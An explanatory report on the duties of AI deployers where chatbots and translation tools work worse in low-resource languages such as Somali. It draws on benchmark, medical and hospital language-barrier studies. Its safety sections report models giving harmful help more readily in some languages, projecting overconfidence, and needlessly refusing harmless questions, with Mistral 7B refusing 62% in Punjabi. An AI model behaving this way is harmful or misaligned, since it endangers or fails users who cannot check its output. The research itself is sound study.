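# What AI deployers owe users in languages where their systems are less reliable

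## What does it mean to offer an AI system in a language it handles less well?

Companies, hospitals and public agencies offer AI systems such as chatbots and translation tools in dozens of languages. These tend to work worst in languages with little digital text, and the people who use them in those languages often cannot easily tell that the systems are less reliable. Hospitals and courts faced a similar problem long before AI, because they have always served people who do not speak the institution's language. In both settings, the question is what an organisation owes people when its service is less reliable in their language.

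A hypothetical children's hospital gives parents an AI assistant when their child goes home. The assistant explains the discharge instructions, such as which medicines to give, how to look after a wound and when to call a doctor. Parents can use it in English, Spanish or Somali, but it makes more mistakes in Somali. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, which tested a Microsoft translation tool on instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued. Professional translators, who did not know which versions were machine-translated, found errors serious enough to affect care in 92% of the tool's Somali sections and 7% of its Spanish ones. A general language model also seems reliable in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*,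 Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate.

### Provider, deployer and user

A provider develops an AI model or system and makes it available to others. A deployer puts the system to use, and the user is the person who relies on the output. In the hospital, an AI company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the parent is the user. If a city benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing aid, the office is the deployer, the firm that supplies the model is the provider and the applicants are the users. With a consumer chatbot, the same company often trains the model and runs the app, so it is both provider and deployer to a Somali speaker who pastes in a discharge sheet at home.

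The distinction between vendor and deployer matters because they can fix different things. Staff at Seattle Children's tried to improve the Microsoft tool with the hospital's own translated leaflets: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. They could not try this for Somali because the vendor had not enabled the option. It might not have helped much, since bilingual reviewers preferred the adapted version only in Vietnamese. A deployer in that position cannot repair the model, but it still decides whether to offer the Somali version, for which tasks, and with what checks.

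### Why quality differs between languages

Language models learn from text, and some languages have far more of it than others. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of web text in almost 200 languages, with 16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in English and 658 billion in Spanish. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) counted about 505 million Somali tokens in the previous edition of that collection, which held 471 billion in Spanish. The two counts use different methods, but that would not explain a gap of several hundred times. Some languages have even less text. Yoruba made up 0.0009% of an early 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a large web archive, against 43% for English, according to *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025).

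The text that does exist is often poor. In the Somali part of the earlier HPLT edition, which its makers had already cleaned, Dahir found that 17% of documents were exact copies of others and that more than half of those long enough to keep contained garbled characters. News, politics and religion dominate, with little conversation or technical writing. For up to 25 languages in HPLT 3.0, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. Models do worse the further a task is from their training data, as the researcher Sanmi Koyejo explains in Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*. A model that learned a language mostly from scripture is therefore likely to do worse with instructions for a feeding tube.

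After this first stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its answers. The model gets much of its helpfulness, and learns most of what to refuse, from this training. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the example answers are almost entirely in English. Safety data is also mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only.

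Whether that matters depends on how well English safety training carries over to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with two Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled. They retrained the models to refuse harmful requests, using either English examples alone or examples in 12 European languages. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to about 9% of harmful requests in the six less-resourced languages and about 1% in the others. Training in all 12 languages brought both figures below 1%. For the smaller model, English-only training worked slightly better. English safety training may carry over less well to non-European languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 paper on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, examined the internal activity that accompanies refusal in English. For most pairs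 of model and language, harmful requests produced less than a tenth of that activity.

Software also splits text into tokens less efficiently in some languages than in others. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, which developers build mostly from English and other languages common online, so a frequent English word usually gets its own token, while a Somali word tends to break into pieces. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) counted 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per Somali word with the tokenizers of four open models, and about 1.1 per English word. The Somali language only partly explains this gap, since a tokenizer that Dahir built from Somali text needed 40% fewer tokens than GPT-4's for the same sentences.

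In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured the effect across 20 African languages, not including Somali. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Companies charge for models by the token, so the service costs more. Answers also take longer, and the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) fills up sooner. In a long Somali conversation, the discharge sheet might drop out of the window earlier than in English.

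The evidence that this splitting makes answers wrong is less clear. Somide found no significant link between splitting and GPT-4o's accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025), covering 10 models and 16 African languages, found lower accuracy where words split into more tokens, but the link was significant in only about half of its tests. Languages whose words split into many tokens also tend to have little training text, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

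### Why many speakers can still mean little data

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. Somali has about 25 million speakers, roughly as many as Dutch, but Dutch has far more text prepared for AI training and testing. Koyejo makes a similar comparison between Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, and Welsh, which is well documented despite having far fewer speakers.

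The amount of data available in a language depends more on money, institutions and early access to technology than on how many people speak it. Peppin and colleagues also point to political repression and to the small number of countries where most dataset builders work. Their laboratory, Cohere Labs, recruited volunteers around the world to write training data. Contributions in Burmese stopped suddenly when civil war broke out, and the organisers could not get thank-you gifts delivered to contributors in Somalia. The gap between languages can also widen because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote and use models to grade the results, and both methods work worst in languages where models are already weak.

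The label "low-resource" is at best a rough guide to reliability, and a hospital cannot tell how reliable its assistant is from the name of the language alone. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) gives Amharic and Haitian Creole as examples of low-resource languages, while Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compared only European languages, put Polish and Czech in their low-resource group. Systems can also do badly in languages with plenty of data. The Seattle tool made serious errors in about half of its Chinese sections, and Martos and colleagues note that machine translation is known to do worse between languages whose grammar differs as much as that of English and Chinese.

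### Three kinds of reliability

A system can be "worse in Somali" in several ways. One is that it may get the content wrong, by giving the wrong medicine or dose or leaving something out. Among the Seattle team's examples of serious errors, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube", and the "changes in sensation" a patient should have expected after surgery became "changes in poetry".

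Another is usable language, meaning grammar, vocabulary and a reading level that a tired parent can follow. A system can fall behind on this even when its content is equally good. The Seattle tool's Spanish was about as accurate and complete as the professionals', but the graders scored it lower for fluency (3.82 against 4.20 out of 5).

The remaining kind is safe behaviour. A system behaves safely if it refuses harmful requests, recognises a crisis, and does not refuse harmless questions (over-refusal). Dahir put 100 harmful requests to four small open models in both English and Somali. The models refused 83 to 100 of them in English and only 5 to 60 in Somali. Three of the four models mostly produced Somali output that was incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, so the drop in refusals does not by itself show a collapse of safety. One of these models, Aya-23-8B, gave harmful help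 17 times in English and only 4 times in Somali. But it also refused 34% of a separate set of harmless Somali questions and answered just 2% helpfully, which made it close to useless for a parent.

These are small, older models, and Dahir alone translated the prompts and checked the labels, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The distinction between gibberish, refusals and harmful answers still matters, because a test that counts only refusals would score gibberish as dangerous, while one that counts only harmful answers would score it as safe.

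Refusal tests also miss much of what a hospital would worry about. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for overlooking cases where a model accepts a user's dangerous premise. Suppose a parent writes in Somali that the baby is limp and hard to wake, and adds that this must be the anaesthetic wearing off. The assistant has to recognise an emergency and contradict the parent in clear Somali, which refusal tests don't measure because the message contains nothing to refuse.

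### Why users often cannot tell

A Somali reader can recognize broken Somali, but a fluent sentence with the wrong dose is harder to catch. The parent could find the error by comparing the sentence with the English sheet, but a parent with what US law and medicine call limited English proficiency may be unable to read that sheet. The nurse can read the English but probably not the Somali.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied people in much the same position. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Each visitor saw short Spanish messages with English translations, some with planted errors, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Visitors with strong Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. Those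 with no Spanish noticed neither, even though English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences in a pilot test.

The result may not transfer neatly to a worried parent, because only 63 of the visitors knew no Spanish and nothing was at stake but a game. Xiao and colleagues' explanation probably still applies. People who didn't know the source language often relied on a translation, whether or not they believed it, because they couldn't judge it and had nothing else to go on. Visitors also learned after every round whether they had chosen the right picture, and experiencing the effect of an error made people reconsider using the tool. A parent who gives the wrong dose may not find out until the child is ill.

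The system's tone can make this worse. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to say how sure they were of their answers. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, and its error rate was higher in all four non-English languages tested than in English. GPT-4o is an old model, and all five languages are well-resourced, so we can only guess how confident current systems sound when they are wrong in Somali.

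Wisniak quotes a warning from the US standards agency NIST that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone, and that those it serves badly could end up worse off than with no system at all. Three obligations might address this risk, alone or together. Disclosure would require the deployer to tell users, in their own language, that the service is less reliable in that language. Parity testing would require the deployer to measure whether the system performs comparably across languages on the tasks people use it for. Capability limits would restrict what the system does in the weaker language, from having a person review the output to withdrawing the service.

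## How large are the differences between languages in 2026?

The language gap is the difference in a system's accuracy, safety or quality between one language and a comparison language, usually English. By late 2026, the strongest models have nearly closed this gap on exam-style questions, even in some low-resource languages. Cheaper models and many open ones still do much worse in those languages, and even strong models can do worse in them on messier tasks.

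### Exam questions

The most recent figures from a provider are in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models. It reports scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects in 42 languages. The November 2026 version covers 15 languages and four models, from Fable, the most capable, to Haiku, the smallest and cheapest. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score, so 100% would mean no gap. Five of the languages are enough to show the pattern:

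| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The four models are within two points of one another in Spanish but 11.5 points apart in Yoruba. A deployer that picks the cheapest model therefore disadvantages its Yoruba speakers much more than its Spanish speakers, who will barely notice the difference.

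A year earlier the gaps were far wider. In Anthropic's October 2025 table, Claude Opus 4 reached 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba, and Haiku 3.5 reached 46.1%. Haiku 3.5 therefore got at most 46% of the Yoruba questions right, on a four-option test where guessing would get 25%. The cheapest model in the current table does better in Yoruba, relative to English, than the best model did then.

The two tables are not strictly comparable. For the older one, Anthropic used English questions professionally translated into 14 languages, while the newer one uses a different test set, Global-MMLU. The new scores also leave out questions that the model did not answer or that safety filters blocked, which make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. That is much smaller than Haiku's rise from 46% to 87% but larger than Fable's entire gap in Yoruba, so the ranking of the best scores deserves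 little weight.

A bigger problem for deployers is that Anthropic ran every model in the new table at maximum effort, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. The extra reasoning costs money and takes time, so a hospital that wants its assistant to reply within seconds would probably choose a lower setting. The table has no scores for lower settings, so it is best read as showing what the models can do when money and time are not constraints.

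Anthropic reports its tests of new models in system cards. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, was its first to include the accuracy gap between English and some low-resource languages.

### Why a percentage of English can mislead

A model can score close to 100% of its English result in another language and still make many more mistakes there. If it answers a share *E* of the English questions correctly, and its score in the other language is a fraction *r* of that, its error rate in that language is 1 − *r* × *E*. Anthropic's table gives *r* but not *E*, so *E* has to be assumed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, that model averaged 94.0% across all 42 languages, so 95% is a reasonable guess for Fable 5.2 in English. The assumed figure for Haiku 5.5 is 88%.

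On these assumptions, Fable gets 5 questions in 100 wrong in English and 6.4 in Yoruba. Haiku gets 12 wrong in English and 23.4 in Yoruba. Haiku's Yoruba score is 87% of its English score, but it makes nearly twice as many errors in Yoruba. For someone who relies on the answers, the number of errors matters more than the ratio between the scores.

The same figures show that error rates also depend heavily on the choice of model. A Yoruba speaker who uses Fable would see about half as many errors as an English speaker who uses Haiku. A small gap between languages is reassuring only if the English score is good enough for the task, because a deployer could also have a small gap by serving everyone equally poorly.

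Averages over many languages hide problems too. If a model's score fell by 20 points in one of 42 languages, its average would fall by less than half a point, even though speakers of that language would have a much worse system.

Multiple-choice scores also cover only part of what a user needs, because a model can pick the right option without being able to write a clear paragraph in Yoruba. Questions first written in English may favor models that learned mostly from English text, but this does not seem to fully explain the high scores. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. All ten Indian languages have far more speakers than most low-resource languages, though, and the system card gives only the average.

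### Medical questions

*HealMed* (2026), a medical test published in August, comes closer to measuring what a hospital needs to know. It translates 1,000 English items from existing medical datasets into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts who knew both languages checked and corrected each translation, because a bad translation can change a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

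Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether one clinical statement followed from another. Five were proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services: Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Anyone can download and run the other nine, three of which were trained specially for medicine. A hospital might prefer a downloadable model so that patient data can stay on its own computers.

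The researchers compared each model's average accuracy in the six languages with more data, including English, to its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The proprietary models' accuracy was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in those three languages, but they still answered 79% to 84% of items correctly, while none of the other models got above 60%. The medical models' accuracy was 13.6 to 20.8 points lower, so training in medicine did not make up for weak language skills.

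A good overall score did not guarantee a small gap either. Two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, had almost the same overall accuracy across the nine languages, at 65.0% and 65.3%. In the lower-resource group, Qwen's accuracy dropped by 26.8 points and Gemma's by 9.7. A hospital that compared only the overall scores would have had little reason to prefer Gemma, even though the choice would probably have made a noticeable difference to its Zulu-speaking patients.

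Results also differed greatly within the lower-resource group. The models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese, while most of the losses were in Swahili and Zulu. The last column below comes from a separate part of the test, in which ten of the models wrote free answers and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Language | Average accuracy lost against English, 14 models | Written answers scoring below 3, ten models |
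|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

Hardly any of the 14 models lost close to the average of 28.9 points in Zulu. Nine lost at least 20 points, and these were almost certainly the nine downloadable models, given how small the proprietary models' gaps were. If the five proprietary models lost about 5 points each, the other nine must have lost about 42 on average to produce that overall average. A Zulu speaker would therefore get either a system that works nearly as well as in English or one that fails badly, depending on which model the deployer used.

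The written answers showed a similar split. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both. All eight downloadable models in this part of the test did worse in the lower-resource languages, by as much as 1.38 points.

Most of the faults the judge found in Swahili and Zulu concerned language. It marked problems with medical terms in 50% of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones, and serious problems with fluency in 40% and 53%. In Zulu, 31% of answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language. Low safety scores were less common, at 17% in Swahili and 23% in Zulu. Language errors can also be unsafe, since a patient who reads the wrong word for a medicine or a body part may do the wrong thing.

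These written-answer results are less certain than the accuracy scores because they depend on the AI judge. The researchers compared its scores with medical experts' scores for 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Thai, 96% of the judge's scores were within one point of the experts', but in Japanese only 64% were. They didn't make this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, where the reported problems were worst. The broad pattern is still credible because the same languages and kinds of model did badly on the multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers.

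Refusals explain little of the difference. Among four proprietary models that the team checked, GPT-4o declined 1.5% of the medical questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined none in any of the three languages.

In a larger study of slightly older models, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tested 56 models in 12 languages with a medical dataset called GlobMed. Nearly all the models, including the proprietary ones, did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. The best proprietary model answered 77% of questions correctly across all 12 languages.

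Measurement partly explains why this seems to conflict with the small gaps that *HealMed* found in proprietary models. With thousands of questions, a gap of a few points can be statistically significant, so nearly all models can have a gap even if the best models' gaps are small. The GlobMed team also tested models from 2025 or earlier and ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, which is probably closer to how a cost-conscious deployer would use it than Anthropic's maximum setting. The two studies are not independent, because *HealMed* uses the same six datasets for its questions with fixed answers, and most of its translations began as GlobMed's.

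Yang and colleagues also found that developers can narrow the gap in small models. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns) on their multilingual medical data. Average performance rose by nearly 40%, and the largest gain in a low-resource language was more than threefold. Such large gains suggest that the small models had lacked suitable training data more than the capacity to learn the languages. GlobMed covers only seven low-resource languages, so someone still has to produce such data for the others.

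### Where the gap is small, and where it persists

Some medical studies have found almost no gap. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of 4,917 patients with rare genetic diseases, each in ten languages. The model put the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% of cases in the other languages. Its top three suggestions included the correct disease in 27.0% of cases in English, within a range of 25.4% to 28.6% across all ten languages. A smaller medical model, Meditron3, did slightly worse in English than in most of the other languages.

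This is good evidence that a model can apply medical knowledge it learned mainly in English to a question in another language. It is much weaker evidence about Somali. Every language in the study makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, a web archive in which Yoruba's share is roughly a thousandth of 1%. The task was also unusually tidy, because a program built the descriptions from sentence templates and a medical vocabulary that experts had translated, and the model gave its diagnoses in English. It never had to interpret a patient's own words or write advice in the patient's language.

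Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, tested advice that patients might read. They asked six leading models 36 questions about a disease that destroys the hip joint, in both English and Chinese. The models were ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and three from Chinese companies. Two orthopaedic specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them.

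Clinical accuracy was similar in the two languages, and the specialists found no seriously unsafe answers in either. But ChatGPT's Chinese answers were less clear about what patients should do and more often left out minor safety points. The researchers would have missed these differences if they had measured only accuracy. None of the models met the study's reading-level target for patients in either language, so the advice was too hard to read in both. Chinese has far more training data than most of the languages in which users need protection.

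A strong model can still lose accuracy when interpreting informal language. *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance* (Jannah, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 640 short texts in each of 12 languages, written in the style of social media posts. The model had to decide whether each writer was reporting any of eight conditions, such as fever, cough or influenza.

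The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of symptoms reported by the model that are present) with recall (the share of present symptoms that the model finds). GPT-5 scored 0.812 in Japanese, 0.791 in English and 0.716 in Lao. The difference between Lao and English was larger for recall. On average across the eight conditions, the model missed about 34% of cases in Lao and 25% in English. If a health agency used such a system to watch for outbreaks, it would get fewer warnings from Lao speakers than from English speakers, even if the same number in each group were ill.

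Indonesian appears in both Anthropic's table and the symptom test. In Anthropic's table, Claude models reach 97% to 99% of their English scores in Indonesian. In the symptom test, GPT-5's F1 score in Indonesian was 0.731, or 92% of its English score. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a good exam score isn't enough to tell how well a system will understand an informal message, which is what a parent asking about a sick child is more likely to write.

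The prompt also affected the gap between languages. Jannah and colleagues tried five prompts with GPT-5 and chose the one that gave the most even performance across languages, even though some others had a higher average. A deployer that chose its prompt for the best average could therefore end up with a wider gap without noticing. The gap also remained in models adapted for Southeast Asian languages. These results call for some caution because people translated the posts from Japanese into the other languages, which may have helped the Japanese score and introduced errors elsewhere.

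### Harmful requests and needless refusals

The evidence on safety is more divided, mainly because researchers have tested different models. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded in August that models remain less safe in low-resource languages. But many of the review's most striking results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so providers have had years to work on the problem those results describe.

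Newer models from several companies do much better. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, May 2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test with 13 mostly recent models, collecting 81,900 answers to harmful requests in ten languages. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

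The safety gap was half a point or less for GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lee and colleagues write that all the leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were within one point, but in their figures Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in the lower-resource languages. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for the small Korean model EXAONE 3.5 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

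Four open models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, were about as safe on this test in the lower-resource languages as in the others, or slightly safer. In the medical results, by contrast, the open models lagged well behind, though the two studies tested mostly different models. A deployer cannot assume that a model with a small safety gap also has a small accuracy gap.

A model can also have a small safety gap between languages and still be unsafe. Across the 13 models, more than a fifth of answers were unsafe even in the best-resourced languages. As Dahir's Somali tests showed, a model may give few harmful answers because it handles the language badly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, found this pattern in some of the weaker ones. Among models that did understand Yoruba, the gap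 varied widely. GPT-4o Mini was clearly less safe in Yoruba than in English, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in both.

Results can depend heavily on the test. In the main part of their study, Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean using 1,235 harmful requests about matters such as terrorism and organised crime. Across 14 models, answers to the Korean requests were less harmful than answers to the English ones. When the researchers asked for the same things more plainly, that advantage shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. So some of the apparent safety in Korean came from how the original requests were worded. The Korean answers were also about half as long, which leaves less room for harmful detail and probably for useful detail.

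*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested whether models behave consistently across languages. Its 500 prompts, 125 of them harmless, covered subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer from ten models as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The labels agreed across all the languages only 12.8% of the time.

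That number sounds worse than it is, because a prompt counts as consistent only if the answers in all 12 languages get the same label. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the model's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The study also reports a second measure of consistency for each model, which ranges from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 77%.

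Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the test itself. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The test also capped answers at 200 tokens. Answers in languages that need more tokens per word would reach the cap sooner, and an answer that is cut off is more likely to look ambiguous. But the differences between models are too large for these problems to explain. Unsafe answers made up 1% of Grok-3's responses, 2.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's, 21% of GPT-4o Mini's and 50% of the small Qwen 1.5 model's.

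*IndicSafe* also measured needless refusals, which matter more to most users than harmful requests do. Mistral 7B refused 62% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, though this is an extreme case from an old, small model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 27% of all prompts, including harmful ones that it was often right to refuse.

There is less research on harm from ordinary use. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa in which gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, described toxic local products as safe for people. An answer like that can injure someone even when nobody has bad intentions. They also found that African languages have fewer safety tests than other regions' languages, and that tests translated from English tend to miss harms specific to a culture. For example, a translated test would be unlikely to mention a poisonous product used only in northern Nigeria.

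Providers' own safety reports do not fill this gap. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 handles harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language in the usual sense. It published only combined results for all seven. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model), 94.7% of the answers to harmful requests were harmless. With the prompt Anthropic uses in its chat app, the figure was 99.5%. Needless refusals were below 0.5% in both cases. A hospital that builds its own assistant writes its own instructions, so it cannot learn from either result how safe the assistant will be in Somali.

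### Estimating the gap for an untested language

Somali does not appear in Anthropic's table, the GlobMed benchmark, *HealMed* or the safety test by Lee and colleagues. Existing Somali results, such as Dahir's safety tests and the Seattle translation study, provide little evidence about the leading general models of 2026. A hospital would have to guess from results in other languages, which vary widely. Among Anthropic's current models alone, the loss on exam questions ranges from 0.8% for Fable in Swahili to 13% for Haiku in Yoruba.

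Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has already replaced both Claude models that *HealMed* tested in August. It advises developers to test Claude in the languages they plan to use.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the language, the task and the model. The hospital chooses the task and the model, but not the languages its patients speak. This weakens the common excuse that no reliable model is available. A deployer could fairly have said that about Claude models in Yoruba in October 2025. A deployer that now uses a cheap model with twice as many errors in Yoruba has made a budget decision, at least for tasks that a stronger model handles well.

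The decision can still be hard. Stronger models cost more per token, and African languages tend to need more tokens, so the better service is most expensive to provide to the users who need it most. A small clinic may not be able to afford it for every conversation. It could use the stronger model only for the languages in which the cheaper one does badly, but it would first have to find out which languages those are.

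## What happens to patients who do not share a language with their clinicians?

Test scores measure how often a system makes mistakes in a language, but not how often those mistakes hurt people. The closest evidence on injury comes from hospitals, where researchers have long compared patients who speak the staff's language with patients who don't. Most of these studies are American and concern patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). They give good reason to think that language barriers lead to injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain and some outcomes do not seem to get worse.

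### From a misread word to an injury

The best-known case is that of Willie Ramirez, an unconscious 18-year-old who arrived at a Florida emergency department with friends in 1980. *Patients with Limited English Proficiency Pose Risks* (Kusterbeck, 2023) summarises it. The friends told staff that Ramirez was "intoxicado", meaning that he had eaten or drunk something that made him ill. The emergency doctor took the word to mean "intoxicated". Ramirez had an acute subdural haematoma, a bleed that presses on the brain, and was treated late for it. He never recovered fully, and *Intoxicado Case Translation Mishap*, a blog post by The Language Doctors, a company that sells language services, describes him as permanently disabled. The resulting lawsuit ended in a $71 million settlement.

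A good interpreter would have told the doctor that Ramirez had eaten something bad, which was his friends' guess, but he actually had a brain bleed. Still, the misreading gave the doctor an explanation that fitted an unconscious teenager quite well, and so probably removed a reason to keep looking. The friends' word also sounded like an English one, so the doctor probably thought he had understood it and saw little reason to call an interpreter.

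### Harm during a hospital stay

*Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (Divi, Koss and colleagues, 2007) was an early attempt to count how often misunderstandings lead to injuries. Six hospitals supplied incident reports, which staff fill in when something goes wrong, from seven months of 2005, and a nurse graded the physical harm in each. Of the 222 reports with enough detail to grade that involved patients with limited English proficiency, 109 (49.1%) described physical harm, compared with 234 of 794 (29.5%) for English speakers.

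| Physical harm in the report | English speakers | LEP patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 40.1% |
| None that staff could detect | 24.4% | 10.8% |
| Minimal and temporary | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Moderate and temporary | 5.8% | 19.4% |
| Severe, permanent or fatal | 1.4% | 3.6% |

These are shares of reported incidents, not risks per patient. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients from each group and injures 30 in each. If staff report every injury, plus 70 harmless incidents among the English speakers but only 30 among the LEP patients, 30% of the reports about English speakers and 50% of the reports about LEP patients will involve harm, even though both groups had the same risk of injury.

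Something like this may well have happened. An English-speaking patient can tell the nurse that a pill looks wrong, and the nurse can then report an incident that hurt nobody. Incidents without detectable harm made up a much smaller share of the LEP reports. Divi and colleagues could not work out the risk per patient, because sorting admissions by language was too burdensome for the hospitals and none of their reporting systems had a field for language.

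One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 LEP reports, so most of the study's evidence about LEP patients comes from one place. This doesn't invalidate the result, because the statistical tests compared patients within the same hospital. The findings on causes are perhaps more useful than the headline figures. Communication failed in 52.4% of the LEP incidents and 35.9% of the others, and staff misjudged what the patient needed in 14.7% of the LEP incidents and 6.4% of the others.

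A paediatric study from 2020 fixes the main problem, because its researchers knew how many children were at risk. Between December 2014 and January 2017, they asked 1,666 parents at seven North American hospitals which language they felt most comfortable speaking with a doctor or nurse. Of these parents, 147 chose a language other than English. The researchers actively looked for harm instead of waiting for staff to report incidents. Every weekday they checked medical records, incident reports and reports from clinicians, and they interviewed families before discharge. Pairs of doctors who did not know the parents' preferred language then decided whether medical care had harmed the child.

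Care had harmed 26 of the 147 children whose parents preferred another language (17.7%) and 146 of the other 1,519 (9.6%). The researchers adjusted for chronic illness, length of stay, the parents' race and education, the hospital, and a safety programme that began during the study. The adjusted odds of harm (harmed children divided by unharmed ones) were 2.1 times as high for children whose parents preferred another language (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7). For preventable harm, meaning harm from an error, the odds were 2.3 times as high (1.2 to 4.2). Reading "twice the odds" as "twice as likely" slightly overstates the difference, since 17.7% is about 1.8 times 9.6%.

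The unadjusted odds ratio is 2.0, almost the same as the adjusted one. The adjustment could have made a large difference, because about 41% of the children in the limited-English group had a complex chronic condition, compared with 24% of the others, and sicker children receive more treatment that can go wrong.

The result is still based on 26 harmed children, and the confidence interval runs from a modest difference to a very large one. The researchers did not adjust for income or insurance. They also found, to their surprise, that children of more educated parents had higher odds of harm, which suggests that something they hadn't measured was affecting the results. All seven hospitals had interpreters, but the study did not record who used them, so it cannot show whether the extra harm followed conversations without an interpreter. Of the 147 parents, 105 preferred Spanish, so the study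 provides little evidence about Somali speakers.

One of the researchers' explanations is that parents catch errors, and a language barrier makes it harder for them to speak up. A mother who thinks a dose looks too large can stop the nurse only if she can follow what the nurse is doing and object in time.

### Return visits and deaths

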